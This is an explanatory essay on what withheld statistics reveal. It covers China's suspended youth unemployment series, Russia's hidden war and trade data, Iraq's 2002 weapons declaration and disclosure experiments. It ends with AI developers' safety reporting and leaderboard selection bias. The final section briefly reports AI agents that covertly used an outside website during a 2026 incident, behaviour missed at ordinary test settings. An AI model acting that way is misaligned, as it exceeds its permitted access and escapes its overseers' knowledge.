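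On August 15, China's National Bureau of Statistics suspended publication of unemployment rates for young people and other age groups. It kept publishing the overall urban rate, which had risen to 5.3 percent in July, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China stops releasing youth unemployment data as economic figures disappoint* (2023).

The bureau said that its labor force survey needed improvement. Its spokesman, Fu Linghui, said people disagreed about whether to count students who look for work before they graduate. This did not convince most young Chinese, according to DW, but the question was legitimate. Baker-Brian's *China Won't Publish Youth Unemployment Data Amid 'Improvements'* (2023) gives the official figure of over 96 million urban residents aged 16 to 24 in 2022. Cheng's *NBS suspends release of youth unemployment rate* (2023) reports that more than 65 million of them were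 students.

The bureau resumed publishing the youth unemployment rate in January 2024, but excluded students. Bloomberg's *China Says Youth Jobless Rate Excluding Students Was 14.9%* (2024) gives the rate for December. The bureau also began publishing a separate rate for people aged 25 to 29, which Newsday (2024) put at 6.1 percent.

It is hard to say how much of the drop from 21.3 to 14.9 percent came from the new definition. An unemployment rate covers only people who work or are looking for work, so it never included most students. Excluding students lowers the rate only if those in the labor force are more likely to be unemployed than other young people in it. For example, if students made up one in eight members of the youth labor force and 65 percent of them were unemployed, excluding them would cut the rate from 21.3 percent to about 15. So the new definition could explain the whole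 drop, but the season may also have contributed, because graduates start looking for work in the summer. Economists told Bloomberg they needed past figures under the new definition to judge.

The official reason explains the new definition better than the gap in publication. Statisticians can develop a new method while still publishing the old series, and a few months of overlap would have shown how the change affected the rate. The timing also suggests bad news. Under the new definition, the rate peaked at 18.9 percent in August 2025 and again in August 2026, according to Milliyet's *Çin'de genç işsizlik oranı eylülde azaldı* (2026). If 2023 followed the same seasonal pattern, the bureau stopped publishing just before the rate rose above June's level. Outsiders can't confirm this because those figures remain unpublished.

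Some evidence supports the bureau's account. FAU's *New Statistics amid Youth Employment Crisis?* describes how the bureau had changed the unemployment categories in its monthly briefings before. The bureau also kept publishing when the new series reached 18.9 percent, and again when it fell to 17.2 percent in October 2026 (UDN, *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%*, 2026). The most likely explanation is that the bureau had both motives: there was a real problem with its definition, and a record rate made it urgent to stop publishing before solving it.

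### Hundreds of discontinued series

The youth unemployment rate was unusual because officials gave a reason for withdrawing it and later restored it. In the Wall Street Journal analysis *How Bad Is China's Economy?*, Feng and Douglas (2025) found that China had stopped publishing hundreds of series. These included land sales, foreign investment, cremations, a business confidence index and soy sauce production. In most cases the authorities gave no reason.

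China's withdrawals began before 2025. In August 2023, a search of Wind, a Chinese financial data service, found hundreds of discontinued series from national and local statistics bureaus, according to Jennings. By November 2026, *La Chine publie 7 fois moins de séries statistiques* (Saillofest, 2026) had put the number of published series at a seventh of its level ten years earlier.

Counts like these show that outsiders can see less, but they are weak evidence of motive, because statistical offices everywhere drop and merge series. Suppose one series in ten is embarrassing, and officials stop 10 percent of the embarrassing series and 2 percent of the others. Only 36 percent of the discontinued series would then be embarrassing, even though officials were five times as likely to stop an embarrassing one. To estimate these rates, an analyst would need a list of the surviving series, sorted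 by sensitivity as judged before anyone knew which series would stop.

The withdrawal of land sales data is the easiest to read as a sign of bad news, because other data showed that the property market had collapsed. Cremations are a proxy for deaths, so ending that series removed one of the few checks on the official COVID-19 toll, and no comparable outside count exists. For soy sauce, low interest or the cost of collection seems a more likely reason than embarrassment, though in theory the figures could reveal weak consumer demand.

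A user of the statistics bureau's website once asked why an urban unemployment series had ended. According to Feng and Douglas, the bureau replied only that the ministry supplying the data had stopped sharing it. If that is true, the bureau had nothing to publish, and the question is why the ministry stopped sharing the data.

Officials may also stop publishing a series because outsiders are using it to check another one. The economist Yi Fuxian argued in the mid-2000s that tuberculosis vaccinations were a better guide to births than China's population data, since every newborn must have the vaccine. Feng and Douglas cite a private think tank's count of 5.4 million such vaccinations in 2020, when the government reported 12.1 million births. A year later, a state drug-control institute stopped publishing its weekly vaccine data.

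That sequence looks suspicious, but the institute stopped releasing data on other vaccines too, and the count may have been a bad proxy for births. If the count did reflect births accurately, more than half of the officially reported babies did not exist. Children born in 2020 reach school age in about 2026, so school enrollment should soon provide a check on an error that large, although the same state compiles the enrollment figures.

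### Substitutes for the missing figures

Economists now follow cinema receipts, night lights, cement factory operating rates, electricity generation, and location data from the technology company Baidu. One economist told Feng and Douglas that he counts news stories about gym and beauty salon owners who disappear with their customers' membership fees. Import figures are more useful than most of these because China's trading partners record the same shipments.

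Estimates of China's growth vary widely. For 2024, the government reported growth of 5 percent, exactly its target. A method that Goldman Sachs based on imports and similar data gave 3.7 percent, and Rhodium Group estimated 2.4 percent, according to Feng and Douglas. In *China's economic data is famously unreliable*, Gordon (2025) gives Rhodium's figure as 2.8 percent and lists Goldman Sachs among the institutions whose estimates match the official rate, so the bank apparently did not consider its import-based figure conclusive. Christopher Beddor of the research firm Gavekal told Gordon that no alternative was generally accepted.

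Private figures can disappear too. In 2022 the Beike Research Institute reported that the average housing vacancy rate in 28 Chinese cities was higher than in the United States, then retracted the report within days and apologized. At a conference in Washington in December 2024, the economist Gao Shanwen said that growth in recent years "might be around 2%", but admitted that he did not know the true number. Xi Jinping ordered that he be disciplined, according to Feng and Douglas. Some pessimistic estimates may therefore be missing when an analyst averages the private figures still in circulation.

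However, China does publish some data that looks bad. Rhodium Group points out that it still releases plenty of economic series, and that only a small proportion of them suggest strong and stable growth. The fact that China still publishes a series is therefore weak evidence that the data in it is good news.

More recently, on November 30, 2026, the Shenzhen Stock Exchange stopped publishing four real-time measures of money flowing into and out of exchange-traded funds, according to The Standard's *Shenzhen Stock Exchange stops real-time ETF flow data release*. Traders had used them to estimate purchases by the "national team", the state-backed investors who support the market. The exchange gave data providers no explanation, but the withdrawal probably had little to do with bad news.

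The obvious motive for withdrawing the figures is to stop traders from profiting by anticipating the state's trades. The change also brought Shenzhen into line with Shanghai, which has never published such figures. It would be a mistake to read the withdrawal as a sign that the market was weak. Fund reports may later reveal some of the state's holdings, but they cannot replace a real-time series.

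### What Russia stopped publishing

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it withdrew data directly relevant to the war and Western sanctions. In April 2022 the customs service stopped publishing detailed foreign trade figures, saying it wanted to prevent mistaken estimates and speculation about imports. The authorities also restricted data on oil and gas, and in 2023 the statistical agency Rosstat stopped publishing monthly oil production figures. Officials argued that hostile countries could use energy data to pressure Russian companies.

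In 2023 Russia's customs service released trade totals for 2022 by broad groups of goods, without a breakdown by country. Exports had risen by about a fifth, to roughly $590 billion, while imports had fallen by about 12 percent. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from the missing data that exports were collapsing. A better explanation is that a table of goods by country would help foreign governments find the intermediaries who were evading sanctions. Russia may also have wanted to hide the fall in imports. Trading partners' statistics provide an independent check on much of this trade, as they did for Soviet exports, but they miss trade with countries that publish late or not at all.

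Russia's oil production is harder to check than its oil exports. Importers' records and tanker tracking show much of what leaves the country, but estimates of production also depend on how much Russian refineries use and how much goes into storage. Sanctions gave the government a good reason to hide production figures whether production was rising or falling, so the missing series is weak evidence of either.

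*Moscow Doesn't Release All the Data It Collects* (Goble, 2022) summarizes the view of Dmitry Nekrasov, a former analyst in the Russian presidential administration, which resembles Bergson's. Nekrasov often saw data that the state collected and never published, but he "did not once encounter" a published figure that differed from the internal one. He thought falsification was too easy to detect where much related information was available.

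His testimony is useful but limited in the same way as a captured document, because false figures can deceive officials too. His argument also implies that withdrawals should reduce confidence in the remaining figures, because if published detail makes lying difficult, removing it makes lying easier, whatever the government's reason.

Accounts differ on when Rosstat stopped publishing mortality data. The Kyiv Independent reports that in 2023 Rosstat received an order to stop publications linked to demographics. Meduza's *The deadliest year yet* (2025) says that Rosstat stopped publishing overall mortality figures in the summer of 2025. The two reports may describe the loss of different levels of detail, in which case Rosstat withdrew the data in stages. Researchers had been using death registrations to estimate military losses as excess deaths, so officials had both military and political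 reasons to withhold them. Observers cannot tell from the gap alone which reason mattered more, but they can still recover much of the missing information from another official source.

### War deaths in the inheritance register

Russia's Probate Registry is a public database of inheritance cases. Two independent Russian news outlets, Mediazona and Meduza, use it to estimate how many soldiers have died:

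1. Mediazona, BBC News Russian and volunteers compile a list of dead soldiers by name, from relatives' posts, local media and official statements.
2. They look up the listed men in the registry. This gives the share of known war dead who have an inheritance case, separately for each age and social group.
3. They count how many more men of fighting age appear in the registry than they would expect without the war.
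4. They divide the extra cases in each group by that group's share from the second step.

For example, if 40 of every 100 known dead in one age group have an inheritance case, 1,000 extra cases in that group imply 2,500 deaths. Prisoners are less likely to leave anything to inherit, so each of their cases represents more deaths.

The latest estimate, from Mediazona's *352,000 deaths in four years* (2026), is 352,000 deaths by the end of 2025. It covers Russian men aged 18 to 59 whose deaths the state has recognized. It leaves out foreigners in the Russian army and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), men whom Russia mobilized in occupied Ukraine.

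About 261,000 of the deaths come from the calculation described above. The other 90,000 are men whose deaths the authorities registered at least 180 days late, often because there was no body and a court had to declare them dead. Mediazona found 52,000 extra inheritance cases with such delays and converted them to deaths at the usual rate, which implies that about 58 percent of the dead have a case. The result would be 104,000 if the true share for this group were 50 percent, and 80,000 if it were 65 percent.

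Court records provide a second estimate. In 2024 and 2025, Russian courts received 86,500 more claims to declare people missing or dead than would have been normal before the war. The close match with 90,000 is reassuring but partly luck. The court figure counts some men more than once and misses others whose deaths the authorities registered late, without a court ruling. Mediazona was left with 61,800 claims after removing every kind that might be a duplicate. Using that number would lower the total to about 323,000.

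Another error makes the estimate too low. The 90,000 covers late registrations only for deaths up to the middle of 2025, because a man who died that autumn and whose body was not recovered would not yet have appeared in either source.

The method assumes that soldiers missing from the list are as likely to have an inheritance case as listed soldiers of the same age and social group. This assumption resembles Rubin's condition for ignoring missing data, and nobody can fully test it from the list. If families who announce a death also tend to own more property, the unlisted dead will have fewer inheritance cases than assumed, and the estimate will be too low.

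The list itself provides a minimum, which has grown along with the estimates:

| Date of comparison | Estimate from the register | Names on the list | Names as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 120,000 | 58,207 | 49% |
| End of summer 2025 | 220,000 | 125,000 | 57% |
| May 2026 | 352,000 | 217,808 | 62% |

The first row comes from The Moscow Times' *Report Estimates 120,000 Russian Soldiers Killed in Ukraine* (2024), which also gives a likely range of 106,000 to 140,000. The second comes from the Carnegie Endowment and the third from Mediazona. The last share is slightly too high because the May list included men who had died in 2026.

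The estimates in the last two rows are not directly comparable either. The total rises by 132,000 deaths in four months partly because the 2026 estimate was the first to include the late registrations. By the original method, it rose from 220,000 to 261,000, or by about 2,400 a week. That fits Meduza's earlier finding that deaths had exceeded 2,000 a week in some periods.

The list is still growing. By November 6, 2026, it gave ages for 274,000 dead soldiers, according to Mediazona's *How many Russian soldiers died in the war with Ukraine* (2022), a page the outlet updates every two weeks. If the list ever names more than 352,000 men who died before 2026, the estimate was too low. The list cannot show that the estimate was too high, because a man missing from it may have survived or may have died without anyone announcing it, so a full check would need the army's own records.

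### Missing data across many countries

Observers can rarely tell from one withdrawn series how much missing data reveals about a government. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland looked for a general pattern in *Measuring Transparency* (2014) by treating the gaps as data. They recorded whether each of 125 countries had reported each of 240 economic and social variables to the World Bank in every year from 1980 to 2010.

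Simply counting the gaps would treat every variable as equally informative. Instead, they used a model that psychologists developed to score exams, in which hard questions count differently from easy ones. If T is a country's transparency in a given year, the probability that it reports a variable is

1 / (1 + e^−(δ + βT))

Here δ measures how commonly countries report the variable, and β measures how strongly reporting it is correlated with reporting other variables. If δ is 0 and β is 1, a country with T = −1 reports the variable 27 percent of the time and one with T = 1 reports it 73 percent of the time. If β is only 0.1, the probabilities are 48 and 52 percent, so observers can infer almost nothing about a country's transparency from a gap. The model estimates T, δ and β together and assumes that a country's transparency usually changes gradually.

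In related work, the same three political scientists found that democracies report more data than autocracies. *Measuring Transparency, Again* (Hollyer, Ge and colleagues, 2024) extended the index to 2015 and added 24 countries. Eritrea, Turkmenistan and Yemen score consistently badly. Croatia's score jumped between 1999 and 2000, when President Franjo Tudjman died and his party lost power. Many former communist countries improved steadily, especially those that joined the European Union and adopted its statistical standards.

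Autocrats may have a reason to withhold even good figures. Using the new index, Hollyer and colleagues again found that more transparent autocracies have more anti-government demonstrations, perhaps because public data help people realize that others share their complaints. A ruler who fears such demonstrations would prefer to withhold data as a rule.

The index measures a government's tendency to report data, and it cannot distinguish concealment from poverty or disorganization. The scores of Estonia, Latvia and Slovakia dropped sharply around the time they joined the European Union and then recovered. A change in reporting procedures seems a better explanation than a year or two of secrecy.

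Late reporting caused a more serious false alarm in the original index. The index showed transparency falling around the world from 2008 to 2010, during the global financial crisis, and an observer could easily have concluded that governments were hiding bad news. When Hollyer and colleagues downloaded the data again in 2020, the fall had disappeared, because countries had since reported and the World Bank had filled in the gaps. About three-quarters of the post-2008 cells that differed between the two downloads had been empty in the old data and full in the new. The original index had left out the latest two years to allow for delays, but the new one had to leave out five.

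This is one of the few cases where researchers could check many gaps against later data, and the results supported the innocent explanation that the data were merely late. That explanation applies most strongly to recent gaps in international databases. It does not apply to a series that a government has openly discontinued, such as China's land sales.

The United States has no consumer price index for October 2025, a recent example of a gap with a known innocent cause. The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12 because Congress had not approved its funding, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not send staff to collect prices. After the shutdown, the bureau could not go back and collect October's prices.

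The likelihood ratio of the October gap was close to 1, because the shutdown interrupted government surveys of all kinds, whatever they would have shown. The bureau even recalled staff to publish the September price index, for which it already had the data. Someone who didn't know about the shutdown might have suspected concealment, since President Trump had fired the bureau's head in August after a disappointing jobs report, as Gordon notes.

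The same shutdown also left a gap in the unemployment rate, because the bureau could not survey households about October afterwards. It could still publish the number of jobs, since employers keep payroll records. An analyst can often test an innocent explanation for missing data by checking whether the figures still published are the ones that the supposed cause would not have affected.

The missing prices still affected later figures. The bureau carried some earlier rents forward, as if they had not changed in October, and many economists thought this made inflation look too low for several months.

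## How do readers of official data go wrong?

Some readers give too little weight to what a publisher leaves out, and others treat the omission as proof that the publisher is hiding something bad. Experiments have mostly found that readers are too trusting. The best-known case of too much suspicion is the American reading of the weapons declaration that Iraq gave the United Nations in December 2002.

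### Too little suspicion

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory of unraveling in a laboratory game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders for high guesses, so in theory senders should hide only the 1.

Senders disclosed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones, but many receivers were not sceptical enough when a number was withheld, both in their guesses and in the beliefs they stated. How much senders withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to guess, and their expectations were correct on average. As in the earlier example with credulous readers, it can be worth hiding a 2 as well as a 1 if receivers overestimate hidden numbers even modestly.

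Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback. People who read official statistics usually don't get it either. Western demographers waited 12 years for the Soviet government to resume publishing infant mortality figures, and many hidden series are never published.

Film studios provide a test outside the laboratory. They usually show a film to critics before its release, and when they refuse, a sceptical moviegoer should infer that the film is bad. In *To Review or Not to Review?*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10 to 30 percent more revenue at the American box office.

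In a second paper, *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (2013), the same economists ranked films from 0 to 100 by their critics' scores, including reviews published after release. Films withheld from critics before release averaged about 21 and the others about 53, so the lack of early reviews was a strong sign of poor quality. The withheld films also disappointed audiences, who rated them lower than the critics' scores would predict.

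The extra revenue is measured against reviewed films of similar quality, so it is a fairly good test of whether audiences are naive. Even sceptical moviegoers could not tell a dreadful withheld film from a merely poor one. They would overestimate some and underestimate others, but these errors should roughly cancel out, so withheld films should earn no more on average than reviewed films of similar quality.

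However, Brown and colleagues warn that the relationship may not be causal. Studios choose which films to withhold, and a critically acclaimed film would probably not earn more without reviews. Critics' scores for withheld films were also available by the Monday after release, so if missing reviews explained the whole premium, it should shrink after the first weekend. Their estimates instead imply a premium of about 23 percent for the opening weekend and 34 percent for total revenue. Some of the premium probably comes from unmeasured differences between the films.

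Studios withheld about 6 percent of films from critics before release between 2000 and 2005, and 18 percent between 2006 and 2009. Brown and colleagues suggest that the studios may have been learning how little audiences infer from missing reviews.

Voluntary disclosure can stop before everything is revealed, as it did with American salad dressing. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) reports that before nutrition labels became compulsory, every low-fat dressing had one and most higher-fat dressings did not. A shopper could therefore guess that an unlabeled dressing was not low in fat. But Mathios also found that the unlabeled dressings varied widely in fat, and that the fattest lost a significant share of their sales once the law required labels.

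That drop does not prove that shoppers had been naive, because a shopper who correctly estimated the average fat content of unlabeled dressings would still have underestimated the fattest ones. Better evidence is that makers of the leaner unlabeled dressings did not add labels, although labeling was cheap and credible. If shoppers had assumed the worst about every unlabeled bottle, these companies would have had good reason to label theirs.

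### Forgetting what is missing

Readers might ignore missing data because they cannot work out what it implies or because they never think about it. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had chosen. It added numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three to show.

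Suppose a participant sees 130 and guesses "above". The computer then shows 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers must both be below 100, so each is 70 on average, and the best estimate for all six is (520 + 140)/6 = 110.

Participants had to answer questions about these rules correctly before they could start. Even so, many averaged only the numbers on the screen. A comparison group that saw a 70 or a 130 in place of each hidden number did much better, though it had the same information. Among participants who followed a consistent rule, 87 percent either allowed for the hidden numbers fully or ignored them completely.

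Several variations of the experiment suggest that participants often did not think of the hidden numbers. In one, every low number was 70, so anyone who had guessed "above" knew exactly what was missing. Participants still ignored the missing numbers more often when the high numbers were awkward, such as 104 and 128, than when they were all 130. The awkward numbers made the addition harder but did not make the missing values harder to infer. An on-screen reminder about the numbers participants could not see reduced the neglect by about half.

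This seems relevant to analysts who spend months reconciling definitions and prices in a statistical yearbook. They are more expert than Enke's participants, but their calculations are also much harder, and nothing in the yearbook reminds them of the tables that were left out.

People make a related mistake when they learn from other people's results. In an investment game in *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), players could see how others' investments had turned out. They didn't account for how those investments had been selected and were too optimistic, especially when the other investors were more sophisticated. Skilled investors avoid bad projects, so their results make the average project look better than it is. Similarly, a country's pilot programs may look impressive because competent officials chose where to run them.

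### Readers who know about the bias

Argentine households did much better with inflation figures they knew to be false. Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2016), in *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics*, surveyed 3,138 people in December 2012, almost six years after the government began manipulating the index. Official inflation was then about 10 percentage points below most private estimates.

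The survey told some respondents that inflation over the past year had been about 10, 20 or 30 percent, and attributed the number to either an official or an unofficial source. None of these statements was a lie, because Argentina had so many indicators that the researchers could find a real one for each combination. Respondents then gave their own estimates of inflation:

| Rate the survey mentioned | Average estimate if the source was official | Average estimate if the source was unofficial |
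|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

Respondents treated an official 10 percent much like an unofficial 20, and an official 20 much like an unofficial 30, as if they were adding 10 missing points to the official figure. If they had ignored official figures, the middle column would have stayed near 28.3 percent, the estimate from people who heard no figure. The two columns would have matched if respondents had taken official figures at face value.

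The comparison between an official figure of 20 and an unofficial figure of 30 is more convincing than the one between an official 10 and an unofficial 20. The official 10 and unofficial 20 both left the average estimate close to that of people who had heard nothing, so their agreement is less informative.

Cavallo and colleagues caution that some of the reaction may be spurious, because people tend to shift their answers toward any number a survey mentions. In similar experiments, they had found that only about half of the reaction was genuine. Their respondents were also more educated than the population (about 61 percent had completed college or similar training, compared with 16 percent), but weighting the answers to match the population gave similar results.

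Argentines had advantages that readers of selectively released data usually lack. Inflation affected their rent and wages, newspapers discussed the manipulation constantly, and private indices showed roughly how large it was. They also had a false number to correct, which is easier than estimating a missing one. The experiment shows that ordinary people can handle a biased source when they know the size of the bias, but not that they would notice a missing series.

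Distrust also made good news hard to believe. Between December 2012 and July 2013, the unofficial inflation rate fell by 5 percentage points while households' expectations rose by 1. In the experiment, raising the unofficial figure from 20 to 30 percent moved estimates about twice as much as raising it from 10 to 20. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that people had come to suspect any low figure, even one from a private source. They had no survey from before the manipulation to test this. If they are right, a government that lies about inflation can make it harder for honest forecasters to convince people of a real improvement.

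### Iraq's missing proof

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to give them up under international supervision. Iraq declared some and hid others. Until 1995, it denied having had a biological weapons program. UN inspectors left in 1998, and in November 2002 the Council demanded a complete and accurate account within 30 days. On December 7, Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages, in which it maintained that it had no banned weapons left.

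Much of Iraq's declaration repeated earlier documents. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Council in January 2003 that it did not resolve the old questions. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 liters of anthrax and destroyed it in 1991, but gave no convincing evidence of the destruction. Iraq had also declared that it used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but an air force document recorded only 13,000 between 1983 and 1988. The 6,500 bombs unaccounted for would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent.

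Blix described this agent as "unaccounted for". In February he warned the Council not to jump to the conclusion that it existed, though he did not rule it out.

The US government was much less careful. On December 19 the State Department published a list of omissions from the declaration and asked what Iraq was trying to hide. The list included mobile laboratories for making biological weapons and efforts to buy uranium from Niger. The claim about the laboratories came mainly from an informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. Documents describing a uranium deal turned out to be forgeries. Iraq could not have declared laboratories that it did not have, so leaving them out was not evidence that it was hiding them.

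The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, then searched for the weapons and questioned the people who had worked on them. Charles Duelfer directed its final report, the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), which found no stockpiles, only a small number of old chemical munitions. The report judged that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had probably destroyed its biological agents soon afterwards, but even investigators with access to the whole country could not fully document this.

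Iraq had therefore left itself unable to prove that it was telling the truth, because it had destroyed the weapons without inspectors present, partly to conceal how much it had made, and had not kept adequate records. Fear within the government made this worse. According to the Duelfer report, scientists had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces and did not dare tell the regime. They could not tell the inspectors the truth without also revealing it to him.

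Saddam may also have wanted to leave some doubt about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The Duelfer report concluded, largely from interviews with him and his officials, that he wanted sanctions lifted but also wanted to deter Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years. Proving that Iraq had disarmed would have made it look weak to Iran. In December 2002 he surprised his own senior officers by telling them that Iraq had no such weapons.

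Iraq's wish to deter Iran helps to explain its evasions in the 1990s. It explains the 2002 declaration less well, because there Iraq explicitly denied having weapons while under threat of invasion. By then the bigger problem was probably that Iraq lacked proof of its denial.

Unraveling, in which readers treat silence as bad news, requires that publishers with good news be able to prove it. Iraq reported the best possible figure, zero weapons of mass destruction, but nobody could verify it. Analysts also could not assume that Saddam wanted every reader to believe the figure, since he may have wanted Iran to think Iraq still had such weapons.

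Suppose an analyst in late 2002 thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Iraq has hidden weapons, and a 95 percent chance that it would submit an incomplete declaration if it does. If she thinks a disarmed Iraq would submit one only 10 percent of the time, an incomplete declaration raises her estimate that Iraq has hidden weapons to 97 percent. If she realizes that a disarmed Iraq without records would submit one 80 percent of the time, her estimate rises only to 83 percent.

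The *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), by a US commission on the intelligence failure over Iraq, found that analysts had in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have weapons. They had attributed the lack of evidence for weapons to Iraqi deception, and had not seriously considered that Saddam might have ended his programs.

The analysts also overlooked a selection effect in their data. They thought satellite images showed more activity at suspected chemical weapons sites in 2002, but the United States had started photographing those sites more often. More photographs would have shown more trucks even if the number of trucks had not changed.

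The analysts' initial suspicion was reasonable, because Iraq had lied to inspectors for years and had used chemical weapons. The commission doubted that better analysis could have established that Iraq had no weapons. In December 2002, a good analyst could still have thought that hidden weapons were likely, but the incomplete paperwork should not have made her much more confident.

### Checks before interpreting a gap

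Analysts can avoid some of these errors by writing down what each hypothesis predicts before they see the evidence. For Iraq, such a list might have looked like this:

| Possible observation | If Iraq had hidden weapons | If Iraq had destroyed them without keeping proof |
|---|---|---|
| The declaration does not account for old stocks | Very likely | Very likely |
| Scientists refuse to speak to inspectors in private | Likely | Likely, because they fear the regime |
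| Inspectors search suspected sites and find no weapons | Possible | Nearly certain |

Only the last observation would have done much to distinguish the hypotheses. By mid-February 2003, Blix's teams had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and had found only a few empty chemical munitions. If searches on that scale had a 40 percent chance of missing hidden weapons, the analyst at 83 percent should have come down to about 66 percent. The analyst at 97 percent would still have been at 94 percent, because she had given too much weight to the declaration.

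The probabilities in such a list are guesses, but writing them down early makes them harder to adjust later. It also exposes hypotheses that no evidence could count against. If an analyst treats a find as proof of weapons and an empty site as proof of skillful hiding, the inspections cannot change her mind, so she has no reason to cite them.

It also helps to list innocent reasons for a gap and look for evidence of each. The publisher may never have compiled the figure, or may have lost it. The figure may be late, as in the World Bank data that once seemed to show governments becoming more secretive. A subordinate may be hiding it from the publisher. Each explanation has other consequences that the analyst can check. For example, if records were lost, figures that embarrass nobody should be missing too, and if figures are only late, they should eventually appear.

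The list needs a rough probability beside each reason, because anyone can invent an innocent explanation for a single gap. An analyst who accepts every such explanation will be too trusting, like the receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment. Enke's reminder suggests that analysts should be prompted to consider what data might be missing as well as why.

Finally, the analyst should ask what publication would have shown. For Iraq, she should ask which documents would have convinced her that the weapons were gone. Their absence is weak evidence that Iraq was armed if a disarmed Iraq could not have produced them. If no document would have convinced her, she was not using the declaration as evidence.

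Withholding a statistic can suggest that the news is bad, but not how bad. When China suspended its youth unemployment rate at 21.3 percent, the next figure might have been 22 percent or 30 percent, and officials might have withheld either. An analyst who thinks the rate had risen must estimate the increase from other evidence, such as the earlier trend and the usual summer rise. Similarly, the films that studios hid from critics were mostly poor, but few can have been the worst of the year.

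## What do AI developers publish about safety, and what came out later?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta test their AI models for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, and publish some of the results. Like the ministry with its harvest figure, each company knows more than it releases and wants to reassure readers. Several incidents that the companies had missed or kept quiet about came to light in 2026, so we can compare what they published with some of what they left out.

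The main publication is the system card, a report that a developer releases with a new model. It typically gives numbers such as the share of hacking exercises the model completed or how often it refused to help build a weapon. Many large developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance which abilities would be dangerous and what precautions the company would take if a model had them. Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue from the evidence that the remaining danger is acceptable.

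A framework gives outsiders a rough list of figures to expect. If the framework lists hacking as a danger and the next card has no hacking results, readers can see that something is missing. They have no such list for tests a developer runs on its own initiative.

The developer usually chooses the tests, sets their conditions, runs them and writes up the results. The conditions can matter a great deal. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) behind the company's most serious incident that year were using an exceptional amount of reasoning effort. A test at ordinary effort might have missed the behavior, even if its result was accurate for that setting.

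Some developers let outside evaluators test a model before release, but they can also refuse. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, said that access for groups such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that they had to stay on good terms with the company to keep working (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

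### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a yearly attempt by academic researchers to count what developers disclose. (Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT.) Each indicator asks whether a company has disclosed one thing, such as the size of its training data or the results of its risk tests. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compare the three editions so far:

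| Edition | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 | How the researchers got the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | From public sources |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | From reports that companies submitted |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | From companies' reports, or by their own search for six companies |

The method changed in both 2024 and 2025, so the rise and later sharp fall in average scores may not reflect transparency alone. In 2024 the researchers asked companies directly, and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise. In 2025 the researchers revised the indicators and added new companies, including xAI, which scored only 14. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, mentions the new criteria before reporting the fall.

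Changes in rank are better evidence, because each edition scores all companies on the same indicators. Six companies appear in all three editions. Among them, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but last and second to last in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI's fell by 14 points, while Amazon's fell by only 2. The new indicators may suit some companies better than others, but that difference would have to be very large to explain all of these changes.

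Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. It still scored 66, one of the highest totals, so it does not seem to have become more secretive overall.

Companies tend to publish safety results but, according to Wan and colleagues, they often explain little about their methods and don't give enough detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. This matters because a model that has already seen the hacking exercises will look more dangerous than it is, while one that has seen the honesty tests may look safer.

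The index counts disclosures whether or not the news in them is good. Five of the largest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a very high one. If so, many of the gaps in their publications exist because nobody rewards them for filling them, and a figure they leave out may be unremarkable.

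### Private tests and missing cards

A developer can also choose which version of a model to test in public. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should beat it about 64 percent of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries during the period it covers. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points.

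Part of such a gain can be real, because a company that tries ten variants may find and release one that is actually better. But Singh and colleagues also entered their own variants on the real site and found that submitting several can give an advantage even when they are identical or nearly so. Identical variants' scores differ only because of chance in the votes, so that advantage comes entirely from the best-of-many bias described earlier.

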